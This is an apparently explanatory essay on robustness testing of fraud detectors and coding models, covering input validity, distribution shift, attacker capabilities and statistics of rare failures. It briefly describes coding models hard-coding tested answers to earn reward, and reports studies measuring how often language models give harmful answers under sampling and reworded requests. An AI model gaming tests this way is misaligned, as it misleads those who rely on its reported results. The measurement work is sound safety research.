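# Semantically valid adversarial inputs and out-of-distribution inputs as tests of fraud-detection and coding models

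## What makes a test input valid, unfamiliar or adversarial

Robustness testing checks whether a machine-learning model still gives right answers on inputs beyond its ordinary evaluation set. That set usually comes from the same source as the training data, so a high score on it is weak evidence of how the model handles other kinds of input. Engineers get the extra inputs by adding random noise to existing examples, collecting examples from new places or later dates, or searching for inputs on which the model fails. Researchers call inputs found by such a search adversarial. They call inputs out-of-distribution if they are absent from the training data or very unlikely under it.

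Calling an input adversarial or out-of-distribution does not guarantee that it is a fair test. An input can fool a model even if it could never reach the model in practice or has no right answer. A semantically valid adversarial input makes the model err, could occur under the rules of the task, and has a right answer under those rules. "Semantically" refers to what the input means in its task. Valid inputs include a payment that a card network could carry and a list of numbers that a programming problem allows.

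### A fraud detector and a coding model

A card-fraud detector receives a payment's amount, time, country, card network, and merchant category code (MCC), a four-digit code that card networks use for a merchant's line of business. It returns a score, and the bank blocks or reviews every payment that scores above a threshold the bank sets. Engineers train the detector on past payments that the bank has since learned were fraudulent or legitimate from cardholders and investigators.

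Accuracy is a misleading measure of fraud detection because fraud is rare. Suppose that 100,000 payments include 200 frauds. A detector that never flags anything is right 99.8% of the time. A second detector flags 800 payments and catches 160 of the frauds. It raises 640 false alarms and misses 40 frauds, so its accuracy is only 99.32%, lower than that of the detector that does nothing. Precision and recall describe the second detector better. Its precision, the share of flagged payments that are fraud, is 20%, and its recall, the share of frauds that it flags, is 80%. Lowering the threshold for flagging a payment usually raises recall and lowers precision. The area under the curve of precision against recall across all thresholds (PR-AUC) measures how well the detector ranks frauds above legitimate payments. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores about the share of frauds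 in the data, here 0.002. Because this baseline depends on the fraud rate, PR-AUC values from test sets with different shares of fraud are not directly comparable.

A coding model receives a prompt and returns a program. The prompt contains a specification, which states what the program must do and which inputs it must accept. For example, the program might have to read a list of n whole numbers, where n is between 1 and 100,000, and print the difference between the largest and the smallest. The model may also receive a few visible tests, each pairing an input with its correct output, and can run its program on them. The grader keeps other tests hidden. If every visible test has five to ten numbers, a program that begins by comparing the first two numbers can pass them all but crash on a list with only one number.

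A tester can test either a coding model or the program it writes, and the two are easy to confuse. The tester can reword the model's prompt and see whether it now writes a worse program, or give the finished program, which takes lists of numbers, an awkward list.

### Validity, likelihood and origin

An input to ordinary software is valid if it satisfies the program's preconditions, as *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) explains. For example, a square-root function for positive numbers should raise an exception when given a negative one. Learned models don't check their inputs this way. A classifier of animal pictures accepts any image of the right dimensions and returns the name of an animal even if the image shows a car. The paper therefore defines an input to a learned model as valid if a person who knows the domain can confidently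 give it one of the task's labels. It treats realism separately, since a heavily edited photograph of a dog may look unreal and still plainly show a dog.

That definition works less well for payments than for pictures, because people can't tell whether a payment record is possible by looking at it. More generally, an input is valid if it can occur under the task's rules and the task determines a right answer for it. For the program, the specification determines both. For the payment, the card network's rules and the arithmetic between fields determine whether the record is possible, though checking this for an altered record takes separate work. The right answer depends on who made the payment.

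Likelihood is a separate property, which measures how often similar inputs occur in the distribution from which the training data came. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, draw the distinction for self-driving cars. The engineers specify an operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which they promise the car will work, and the model learns only an approximation of it. If the car is built for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the domain, while a rare European sign is inside it, even though the model may not have learned that sign from the handful of training images that show it. The car's makers are responsible for how it handles the rare European sign but not the Chinese one, although both may be equally unfamiliar to the model. A program that a coding model has just written has no training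 data, so the nearest counterpart is the set of visible tests that the model ran on it.

Whether an input is adversarial depends on its origin. Someone may have drawn it at random, encountered it in ordinary use, or searched for it because the model fails on it. It is adversarial only in the last case. Following earlier work by Ian Goodfellow and others, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) similarly define an adversarial example in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* as an input that an attacker has designed to make the model err. They stress that the defining feature is that an adversary supplied the input, "not that the example itself is somehow special". A tester who searches for failures on the developer's behalf takes the attacker's role.

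The answers on validity, likelihood and origin vary independently, as a handful of cases is enough to show.

| Test input | Valid? | Likely in the training data or visible tests? | Origin | What an error would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A payment record coded half Visa, half Mastercard | No, a payment runs on one network | No | Search, by a method that treats the network field as a number | Nothing about payments in use |
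| An ordinary payment with a few cents of noise on the amount | Yes | Yes | Chance | A real failure |
| A real fraud in a merchant category absent from training | Yes | No | Met in use | A real failure |
| A stolen-card payment that a thief resized until it passed, at an everyday grocery amount | Yes | Yes | Search | A real failure, and one that the thief can repeat |
| A payment dated 1970 because of a common logging fault | No | Yes | Met in use | A fault in the data |
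| A list of one number, where the specification allows 1 to 100,000 | Yes | No | Search | A real bug |
| An empty list under the same specification | No | No | Search | No bug |

The two lists at the bottom differ by a single element, and by any measure of familiarity they look about equally odd beside the visible tests, which have five to ten numbers. A crash on the one-element list is a bug, but a crash on the empty list is not, because the specification doesn't define what the program should print for it. Telling the two cases apart requires the specification, because no statistic about the visible tests can separate them.

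Engineers often use familiarity as a stand-in for validity because they can compute it. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) proposed doing this for image classifiers by learning a model of the training distribution and discarding test images that fit it poorly. The motive was sound, because several well-known generators were producing many invalid test images, and the usual coverage metrics did not distinguish these from valid ones.

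Riccio and Tonella measured how well such a filter agrees with people. They ran five tools that generate failure-inducing images on three data sets: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and ImageNet (photographs of objects in a thousand classes). Two automatic validators and two people from a pool of 220 crowd workers judged each image. Both validators use a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild the training images and rebuilds unfamiliar ones poorly. On average, the validators matched the human verdict 78% of the time.

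Some cases were much worse than that average. One tool, DeepXplore, brightens or blots parts of an MNIST digit, which often leaves the background grey, though it is black in every training image. The two assessors agreed on 93 of its images and judged 75 of them to be readable digits. The validator built on the 2021 proposal rejected 65 of those 75 and accepted all 18 that the assessors had judged invalid, for an accuracy of 11%. On ImageNet, the only error was accepting invalid images. Sinvad, another tool, assembled images out of plausible textures, and both validators accepted all of them, but four of the ten images on which the assessors agreed showed no real object. Four images are limited evidence, but Riccio and Tonella explain convincingly that the small features came from the training data and did not form a coherent whole. A record coded half Visa and half Mastercard has much the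 same fault, since each half is familiar but the combination is incoherent.

As the table shows, an input can be adversarial, out-of-distribution, both or neither, because the first term describes how someone chose the input and the second describes where it lies relative to the training data. Suppose a thief finds that a detector misses fraud in a merchant category absent from its training data, and moves all his purchases there. His payments are both adversarial and out-of-distribution. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) lists adversarial examples as one kind of distribution shift, alongside changes of domain and style. But adversarial inputs can also be in distribution. In the "test set attack" that Gilmer and colleagues describe, the adversary submits ordinary, unaltered examples until the model gets one wrong.

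Gilmer and colleagues point out that if an attacker fixes a procedure without looking at the defender's model, the procedure defines a distribution of inputs, and the defender can collect samples from it and retrain. A bank does this when it learns from last month's frauds. If the attacker adapts to each new model, there is no fixed distribution to learn.

### Distribution shift, and two uses of "semantic"

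Researchers have classified the ways training and deployment data can differ, and their terms conflict with those above. Here x is an input, such as a payment record, and y is its class, such as fraud. $P_{tr}$ is the distribution of the training data, and $P_{tst}$ is the distribution of the deployment data. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines dataset shift as any case in which $P_{tr}(x,y) \neq P_{tst}(x,y)$, and then divides it into types.

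Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and class does not, so $P_{tr}(x) \neq P_{tst}(x)$ and $P_{tr}(y|x) = P_{tst}(y|x)$. If cardholders travel more in summer, for example, the bank sees more foreign payments, but each is as risky as before. Under concept shift, the relation changes but the mix of inputs does not, so $P_{tr}(y|x) \neq P_{tst}(y|x)$ and $P_{tr}(x) = P_{tst}(x)$. Gift-card purchases of a certain size, for example, might be harmless one year and a common way to empty stolen cards the next. Moreno-Torres and colleagues add prior probability shift, in which only the share of each class, $P(y)$, changes and the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same.

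They use "prior probability shift" only for problems in which the class causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, and "covariate shift" only for problems in which the features determine the class. Their typical example of the second kind is card fraud, because they say the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. One could equally argue that the fraud causes the features, since a thief's possession of the card makes the record look as it does. On that reading, a wave of card theft is prior probability shift. The data can't establish which reading is right, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on these terms.

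Real cases also tend to fit more than one definition. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives rising wages as an example of covariate shift. As incomes grow, an old model that rates borrowers by income gradually fails. But if the same income now goes with a different risk of default, $P(y|x)$ has changed too. In fraud, both usually change together. Moreno-Torres and colleagues observe that adversaries in fraud and spam detection keep adapting their data to the classifier, which tends to produce general dataset shift, where no part of the distribution can be assumed to stay fixed. In 2012 they considered shifts in both $P(x)$ and $P(y|x)$ too hard to solve at the time.

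Semantic shift most commonly means "the appearance of novel classes not seen during training", as *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines it. In symbols, some class $y$ occurs in use although $P_{tr}(y) = 0$. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) explains the word "semantic" by treating an image as the product of a semantic part, which alone determines the label, and a covariate part, such as style or lighting. What counts as semantic therefore depends on the list of labels. For example, beach and snow are background in many data sets but are labels in ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet.

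Definitions of semantic shift differ between papers, so a reader has to check the formula in each one. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, test semantic shift with unseen classes but define it with the formula that Moreno-Torres and colleagues call concept shift. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, treat semantic and concept shift as one category, in which $P(x)$ may or may not change. Hodge and colleagues use semantic shift as an umbrella term for concept shift and label shift. Here semantic shift means new classes, and concept shift means a changed $P(y|x)$.

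On these definitions, a fraud in an unseen merchant category is closest to covariate shift rather than semantic shift, because the merchant category is a feature of the record and the classes are still fraud and legitimate. It is an extreme case, since $P_{tr}(x)$ is zero there and the training data contain nothing from which to estimate $P(y|x)$. The standard correction for covariate shift weights each training example by $P_{tst}(x)/P_{tr}(x)$, so it cannot help when there are no training examples in the new category. Semantic shift would occur if, for example, a bank decided to separate payments that a thief made from payments that a swindler talked the cardholder into making. The detector would then face a class for which it has no output.

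Semantic shift therefore has little to do with semantic validity, and an input can show semantic shift and also be invalid. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a fox shown to a classifier whose only classes are cat and dog. This is semantic shift because the fox belongs to a new class. The fox is also an invalid input under Riccio and Tonella's definition, because none of the task's labels is right for it.

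A second confusion is between semantics-preserving changes and semantically valid inputs. A semantics-preserving change alters an existing input but keeps its right answer. For example, someone might reorder a prompt's sentences, or a thief might repeat a payment at a slightly different hour. Semantically valid inputs are a much wider class. They also include inputs that don't start from an existing one, such as a list of one number, and changed inputs with a new right answer, such as a list with a new largest number appended. Studies that look only for semantics-preserving changes leave out both kinds.

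### What an attacker may submit

An attack is realistic only if its assumptions about what the attacker can do are realistic. Gilmer and colleagues sort these assumptions into five action spaces, based on whether the attacker must start from a given example and what the attack must preserve.

- For an indistinguishable perturbation, the attacker receives an example drawn from the data and may change it only in ways that no human could detect.
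- For a content-preserving perturbation, the attacker also receives an example, but may change it at will as long as the content survives. Someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally can crop or re-film the picture to slip past a copyright filter, and the viewers will put up with it.
- For a non-suspicious input, the attacker may build anything that would look real to a human observer. A banned visitor can wear any disguise past a face-recognition camera if the guards take it for a face.
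- For a content-constrained input, the attacker may build anything that carries the required payload. Spam has to deliver its advertisement and malware has to run.
- For an unconstrained input, anything goes. A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone can show its camera whatever works.

Card fraud belongs mostly with spam and malware. The payload is money or goods, and the thief can choose the merchant, the hour and the amount. If the thief needs a particular transfer to a particular account to go through, the case is closer to content preservation. If analysts review the payment by hand, the record also has to look unsuspicious to them. The payment does not have to be indistinguishable from an original, because there is no original to compare it with.

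Gilmer and colleagues note that limits on what the attacker can physically do apply in all five spaces, and in fraud detection these limits largely determine which inputs are valid. A thief chooses the amount of a payment but not the bank's count of the card's payments in the past day. No attacker can send a payment that is half Visa, so a search that produces one has found an invalid input.

Adversarial inputs for code fall into several categories. Someone trying to break a finished program may use any input that the specification allows. The input doesn't have to preserve a payload or seem natural to a human, so this is the unconstrained case with validity as the only limit. Rewording a prompt while keeping the task the same is a content-preserving perturbation, though in most tests it represents a user who happens to phrase things differently rather than an attacker. In a further case,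 the program is the input and the tests are the defence. When training rewards a coding model for passing tests, a program that hard-codes the tested answers earns the reward without doing the task. Gilmer and colleagues connect adversarial examples in general with Goodhart's law, the observation that a metric stops being useful once it becomes a target.

### The dispute over small perturbations

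Most of the research on adversarial examples up to 2018 studied a much narrower game. The attacker receives a random example x with its label y and may add a perturbation δ whose size, by some mathematical norm, stays below a limit ε. In practice the attacker looks for the δ that raises the model's loss L the most:

$$\delta_{adv} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\| < \varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y)$$

The score is the share of examples that the model gets wrong after this treatment. Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty recent papers that followed these "standard rules". *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) still gives the formula, in slightly different notation, as the way to test robustness. The paper's reason for wanting robustness is stable performance "even in unforeseen situations".

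Gilmer and colleagues object that these rules match hardly any real threat. They found no compelling example of a product or service in which an attacker would have to keep a change imperceptible. In the scenarios that papers cite as motivation, attackers have simpler options. Some researchers worried that subtly altered stop signs could fool self-driving cars, but a vandal can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Others imagined a cheque altered so that a neural network reads a larger amount. Forgers already pass bad cheques without fooling any network, and a mismatch between the cheque and the recorded amount only helps the bank to reverse the payment sooner. Two papers defended malware detectors against changes to a small number of features, but malware authors change whatever they like, provided that the code still runs.

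A small norm also does not capture what people fail to notice. Shifting an image by one pixel is almost invisible, but for most images the change is large by any of the usual norms. Many published defences also raised the error rate on ordinary test examples, which leaves the model more exposed to an attacker who keeps submitting unaltered inputs until one is misclassified.

Gilmer and colleagues backed the argument with a small experiment on Madry and colleagues' defence for MNIST, the best then available, which had survived many attempts to break it within the standard rules. They dropped the size limit and required only that the digit remain readable. When they rewrote only the background pixels, the defended model got every image wrong. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also caused errors, after a median of six tries and without any access to the model's internals.

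The best reply comes from Goodfellow, a co-author of the same paper, who dissents on two points. He argues that the ordinary test set represents deployment no better than the perturbed one, because it is realistic only if attackers never appear. He also argues that security depends on how easily an attacker can find errors, repeat them and transfer them to other models, rather than on how many errors exist. Some attacks almost always find errors that occupy an extremely small part of the input space. The sensible course is to estimate how often an attacker will be present. In one comparison reprinted in the paper, a defended model outperforms the undefended one only if attackers using the assumed method are present at least 7.1% of the time.

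Goodfellow also defends work on small perturbations as basic research, independent of security. The early work began from the surprise that a tiny change could flip a good classifier's answer, which suggests that the classifier has learned something other than what people see. Small changes also make new inputs easy to label. If an image is known to show a 5, an image very close to it presumably shows a 5 too, so a tester can score the model on the new image without asking anyone to label it. Gilmer and colleagues call this label propagation. They grant that Goodfellow and his co-authors meant the small-norm game as a toy problem and hoped its solutions would carry over to harder ones. By 2018 the best solutions did not seem to carry over. That counts against the defences, but the game remains more or less as useful for detecting odd generalisation.

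Label propagation can fail even on images. Riccio and Tonella asked assessors whether the generated images still showed a 5, the digit from which the tools had always started. For DLFuzz, a tool that adds slight noise to the pixels, the original label still applied to 99% of the valid MNIST images but only 50% of the valid SVHN ones. The average across all five tools on SVHN was 38%. A search makes this problem worse than chance would, because it keeps the images on which the model's answer differs from the original label. Those include every image that has turned into another digit and that the model classifies correctly.

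For fraud and code, an input's closeness to a known example is a poor guide to the right answer, and testers don't need it. A payment's label depends on who is paying, so a stolen-card payment remains fraud however much the thief changes the amount, and a legitimate payment that differs by one cent remains legitimate. In code, a reference solution (a program that the graders accept as correct) computes the right output for any input that the specification allows, so a tester can use a list of one number directly instead of reaching it through small changes to a list of ten.

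## Why random testing misses failures that a search finds

A tester who can compute the right answer for any valid input still has to decide which inputs to try. Choosing them at random requires no knowledge of the model and works well when failures are common, but as failures get rarer, the number of tests needed soon becomes impractical.

### The chance that every test passes

Suppose a model fails on a share p of the inputs that a random generator produces. One test then passes with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, these probabilities multiply, so the chance that all n tests pass is

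$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

If each random test has a probability p of 1 in 10,000 of exposing a failure, a thousand tests all pass about 90% of the time. Ten thousand tests find one failure on average, but 37% of the time they find none. A 95% chance of finding at least one failure takes about 30,000 tests, the number n at which $(1-p)^n$ falls to 0.05.

The same formula limits how high the failure rate could be after a run with no failures. Since $e^{-3}$ is about 0.05, a failure rate of 3/n would produce at least one failure in n independent tests about 95% of the time. So if n such tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result called the rule of three. After a thousand tests with no failures, this bound is still 0.3%, thirty times the rate in the example. At 99% confidence, the bound rises to 4.6/n.

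Drug-safety researchers apply the rule to side effects that no patient in a trial has had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that a reviewer should ask how thoroughly the trial looked for such effects. The same caution applies to software, because a tester who checks only for crashes will count a wrong answer as a pass.

A program that prints the difference between the largest and smallest of n numbers might fail only when n = 1. If a generator draws n uniformly from 1 to 100,000, each test has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exposing the bug. A thousand random tests then have about a 1% chance of finding it, and reaching a 95% chance takes about 300,000 tests. A tester who reads the specification and tries the shortest list it allows finds the bug at once. A generator that draws n uniformly from 1 to 10 would expose it in about one test out of ten, so the failure rate depends on the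 generator as well as the program.

Reid (1997), in *Software Component Testing*, compared random testing with two systematic methods on real faults in an avionics system of about 20,000 lines of code. Boundary value analysis, in which the tester picks values at the edges of the allowed ranges, had an average chance of 0.79 of detecting a fault and used 13.6 tests per module. Random testing needed about 50,000 tests per module to match it. Equivalence partitioning, in which the tester picks a value from each group of inputs that the program should treat alike, had an average chance of 0.33 and used 7.6 tests. Eight random tests were enough to match it. This is probably because some faults affect a large share of inputs, so random tests soon hit them, while others occur only at an edge. Reid studied a single system and warns against extending the figures to others.

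### Random noise near a decision boundary

Testers of learned models often add random noise to an existing example, which is a weak test when the model has many inputs. Suppose a classifier has d numeric inputs and a linear decision boundary, a flat surface that separates the two answers. If an example lies at distance r from the boundary, a search that moves straight toward the boundary crosses it with a step of length r.

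A random direction runs almost parallel to the boundary when d is large. The part of a random step that points straight at the boundary is roughly normally distributed, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$ times the step's length. If the step has length L and Z is a standard normal variable, then

$$P(\text{cross}) \approx P\left(Z \geq \frac{r\sqrt{d}}{L}\right)$$

Suppose the shortest step that moves an input across a flat decision boundary has length $r$. In $d$ dimensions, a step in a random direction needs a length of $r\sqrt{d}$ to have about a 16% chance of crossing. With 10,000 dimensions, that is a hundred times the shortest length. A random step only ten times the shortest length would cross with a probability below 1 in $10^{23}$, so repeating the test doesn't help.

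Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, compared random and adversarial noise for linear classifiers. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the comparison to curved boundaries. They measure the distance to the boundary along a random line in both directions, which raises the 16% to about 32%. They prove that with high probability this distance is within constant factors of $r\sqrt{d}$ if the boundaries between the example's class and nearby classes are smooth and curve only slightly. They measure the curvature by the largest ball that fits against the boundary on each side. For a single random line, the ball's radius must be at least 5d times r, which is a demanding condition when d is large.

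Fawzi and colleagues also prove that, under a similar condition, a search confined to m randomly chosen directions has a shortest successful step of about $r\sqrt{d/m}$. If m is 1% of d, this is about ten times r, the shortest successful step in any direction, however large d is. Even a very restricted search is therefore far more effective than noise. On four image classifiers, with 1,000 images each, the measured distances averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted ones for values of m down to 1% of d. The evidence is better for the restricted search than for pure noise, because these averages do not cover a single random line and the researchers inspected the curvature only in two-dimensional slices.

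The geometry is only an illustration for payment records. Merchant category and card network are categorical fields, so a value can't move a small distance from Visa towards Mastercard. Even for numeric fields, whether an hour is a larger change than ten dollars depends on the units the engineer chose. Many detectors are also built from decision trees, whose boundaries have corners and so break the smoothness condition. A record with 30 numeric fields has a $\sqrt{d}$ of only 5.5, so random noise has a better chance of working than it does on images. But the miss-probability formula still applies. If only a few combinations of merchant, hour and amount get a fraud past the detector, random changes will seldom hit one, whereas a search can use the detector's outputs to move towards them.

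### A failure rate and an existence proof

Testing a model on random samples from actual use gives an estimate of its failure rate. If investigators check 100,000 randomly drawn payments and find 12 errors by the detector, its error rate is about 0.012%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.006% to 0.021%. The estimate holds as long as later payments come from the same distribution. The failure rate on noisy copies of test examples depends on the noise generator as well as the model, because those copies are not drawn from actual use.

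A search shows that a failure exists and how much effort it took to find, but not how often the model fails in use. If a search finds 50 failures in 100 attempts, the model may still be right on almost every input it receives in use, because the search favoured inputs that were likely to fail. A search that finds nothing doesn't justify the 3/n bound either, since that bound assumes independent draws from the distribution whose failure rate is being estimated.

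Fuzzers are programs that generate large numbers of test inputs automatically. Some use the results of earlier tests to choose later ones, so their chance of finding a bug is supposed to rise as they run. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) discusses the bias this creates in statistics that assume independent tests, which then need a correction. *STADS* (2018) argues that for fuzzers guided by code coverage, the bias fades as new discoveries become rare. Relying on that in practice would be risky. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a study in which existing methods greatly underestimated the risk of undiscovered bugs for this kind of fuzzer.

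Who supplies the inputs determines whether the failure rate matters more than proof that a failure exists. A bank that wants to predict errors on ordinary customers' payments needs the rate. When the bank is defending against a thief, the proof matters more, because the thief can repeat any payment that gets through.

A search can also yield a rate if the tester knows how strongly it favoured each input. This method is called importance sampling. Let P(x) be the probability of input x in use, Q(x) its probability under the search, and c(x) equal 1 if the model fails on x and 0 otherwise. The estimated failure rate from n inputs drawn from Q is

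$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,c(x_i)$$

Suppose a tester draws a one-number list half the time and a longer list otherwise. In 1,000 tests, the program from the earlier example fails about 500 times. Each failure gets a weight of 1/100,000 divided by 1/2, or 1/50,000. The weights add up to about 0.01, and dividing by 1,000 tests gives the correct rate of 1 in 100,000. Q must give every failing input some chance of selection, because the estimate omits failures that the search can never reach.

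### Rare failures of trained agents

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) compared random testing with a guided search on reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error to earn a reward. One kind of agent had to keep a simulated humanoid from falling, and the other had to drive a simulated car without hitting a wall. Each test episode started with a random body position for the humanoid or a random track for the car.

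Agents fail more often early in training, so the researchers used those early failures to train a network to predict which starting conditions were dangerous. To search for failures, they drew a batch of ordinary starting conditions, ran the finished agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. To estimate a failure rate, they also sampled risky conditions more often, then used importance weights to correct for the oversampling.

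| Episodes needed | Random testing | Guided method |
|---|---:|---:|
| First failure, driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| First failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| Failure rate, driving | 11,000 | 750 |
| Failure rate, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

Each first-failure figure is the median, over five agents, of the expected number of episodes needed to find one failure. Each failure-rate figure is the number of episodes needed to estimate the rate within a factor of three of its true value 95% of the time. For the humanoid, the guided method took 33 episodes to find one failure and 15,000 to estimate the rate.

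The humanoid agent had trained for about 300,000 episodes. At one failure per 110,000 episodes, a random test of the same length would find no failures about 6.5% of the time. Random testing was also of little use for choosing between agents. When the researchers compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent, 36 never failed in 500,000 random test episodes, so the test could not rank those 36.

The 33 episodes don't include the time needed to train the predictor, but the search is still much faster when that time is counted. On the humanoid, random testing needed an expected 77 hours to find a failure, while the search needed 6 minutes plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. A more serious limitation is that the search relies on the finished agent failing in ways related to how its earlier versions failed. A simpler search that only replayed conditions from past failures found no failures for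 one humanoid agent, which had learned to handle those conditions but still failed on others. If the predictor wrongly rates a dangerous condition as safe, an estimate of the failure rate from few samples will often be too low.

All the starting conditions came from the agents' training distribution, so the failures the search found were adversarial and valid but not out-of-distribution.

### Rare outputs of language models

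A language model can give different outputs to the same prompt, so a prompt that passes once may fail on another try. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore estimate a probability $p_i$ that prompt i produces the unwanted behaviour. If a model answers each of n prompts once, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

If every prompt has the same probability p of causing a failure, random testing with n prompts finds at least one failure with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. In practice, a few prompts often account for much of the risk. One method takes the ten highest failure probabilities in a small test set and extrapolates how the highest one will grow as the number of prompts increases. It uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, which predicts that $-\log(-\log p_{\max})$ rises roughly linearly with $\log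 n$, where $p_{\max}$ is the failure probability of the riskiest prompt.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. By comparison, 900 pass-or-fail tests with no failures would only put an upper limit of about 1 in 300 on the failure rate. The forecasts can go further because they use the probability of a harmful answer instead of a pass or fail, and because they assume that the pattern among the riskiest test prompts continues beyond the test set. They also assume that prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues did not study distribution shift, and most of their misuse experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful answer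 rather than of all harmful answers.

The paper also raises two objections to searches: they can find failures that are "too rare to ever come up in practice", and they can miss others by looking in the wrong place. The first objection is sound for users who don't adapt to the model, but it is much weaker for attackers, who can run the same search.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much testing one output per prompt can miss. The researchers gave several models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when the researchers took one output per request, choosing the likeliest word at each step. When they drew 10,000 random outputs per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. To estimate the probability of a harmful answer, they also altered the model's internal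 activations to make such answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and corrected for the change with importance weights. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights and depends on an automated judge of harm, which can be wrong.

Other recent methods break a rare event into more likely steps. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) targets probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$ by multiplying the conditional probabilities of successive stages. For example, five stages that each have a 1 in 10 chance give an overall probability of 1 in 100,000. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model but periodically shifts the sampling budget towards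 partial outputs that seem to be heading for a failure.

Even an accurate estimate of a model's failure rate on one prompt may be a poor predictor of its rate on a reworded version. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 non-adversarial rewordings of each request. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. Picking the worst of 25 is a small search, so 28% is not a typical rate for that request.

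## How to tell whether a changed transaction record is possible

Testers usually search for a fraud detector's failures by editing the numbers it receives, which can easily produce a combination that no real payment would generate. To exclude these combinations, they need several kinds of check, from limits on a single field to arithmetic over a card's past payments. FraudBench, a benchmark for fraud detectors, uses constraints of this sort, and a validator does a similar job for program inputs.

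### From single fields to past payments

The simplest checks look at one field at a time. The hour of a payment must be between 0 and 23, its amount must be a whole number of cents, and its merchant category code must be on the card networks' list. A search that treats the code as a quantity may add 0.4 to it and produce a code that doesn't exist.

Engineers often store a category as a row of zeros with a single 1, a format called one-hot encoding. With three card networks, Visa might be (1, 0, 0) and Mastercard (0, 1, 0). Such a row is possible only if every entry is 0 or 1 and the entries add up to 1. This rules out (0.5, 0.5, 0), which adds up to 1 but contains fractions, and (1, 1, 0), which would mean two networks at once.

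Other rules link several fields. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, give the example of a loan, whose monthly instalment I depends on the amount L, the monthly interest rate R and the number of months T:

$$I = \frac{L\,R\,(1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T - 1}$$

The formula sets the instalment so that T equal monthly payments, discounted at the monthly rate R, are worth exactly L on the day of the loan. A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of $332.14. If a search cuts the amount to $9,000 and leaves the instalment unchanged, each field is still plausible on its own, but the record is impossible. Changing the instalment to $298.93 corrects it.

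A repair can satisfy the formula and still produce an impossible record. Keeping the $332.14 payment and shortening the term, for example, would give a term of 31.8 months, but lenders count in whole months. Lenders also round payments to the nearest cent, so the check needs a small tolerance. Without it, the check would reject almost every genuine loan.

A tester has to score a repaired record again, since the repair may undo the failure. Simonetto and colleagues attacked a neural network that judges loan applications. They used projected gradient descent, a standard method that repeatedly nudges an input in the direction that raises the model's error. When the attack ignored the constraints on valid records, it fooled the network on 22.2% of 4,000 applications but never produced a record that satisfied those constraints. The researchers then used a mathematical solver to look for a possible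 record near each altered one. The solver found one for 2.4% of the applications, and none of these records fooled the network. On network-traffic records, the attack fooled the model every time, but only with impossible records. After the repair, every record was possible and none fooled the model.

A possible record may still be out of the attacker's reach. Simonetto and colleagues call the fields an attacker can change "mutable features", and they treat 19 fields of the loan data as immutable. For card payments, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, distinguish raw features, such as the amount and the card's brand, from aggregated features, which the bank computes from the card's or terminal's past payments. They divide each record into fields the thief controls, fields he knows but can't change, and fields he doesn't know. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*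 (2023) reports that Carminati and colleagues counted two fields, time and amount, as freely changeable. A thief can also choose where to shop, but switching merchants changes several fields at once.

| Field | Can a thief with a stolen card change it? | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Yes | The card's later totals and averages |
| Time | Yes, by waiting | Counts over the past hour or day |
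| Merchant category | Yes, by shopping elsewhere | The terminal's history and perhaps the country |
| Card network | No, except by using another card | Everything about the card |
| Card's payments in the past day | Only by paying or waiting | Amounts, times and averages |

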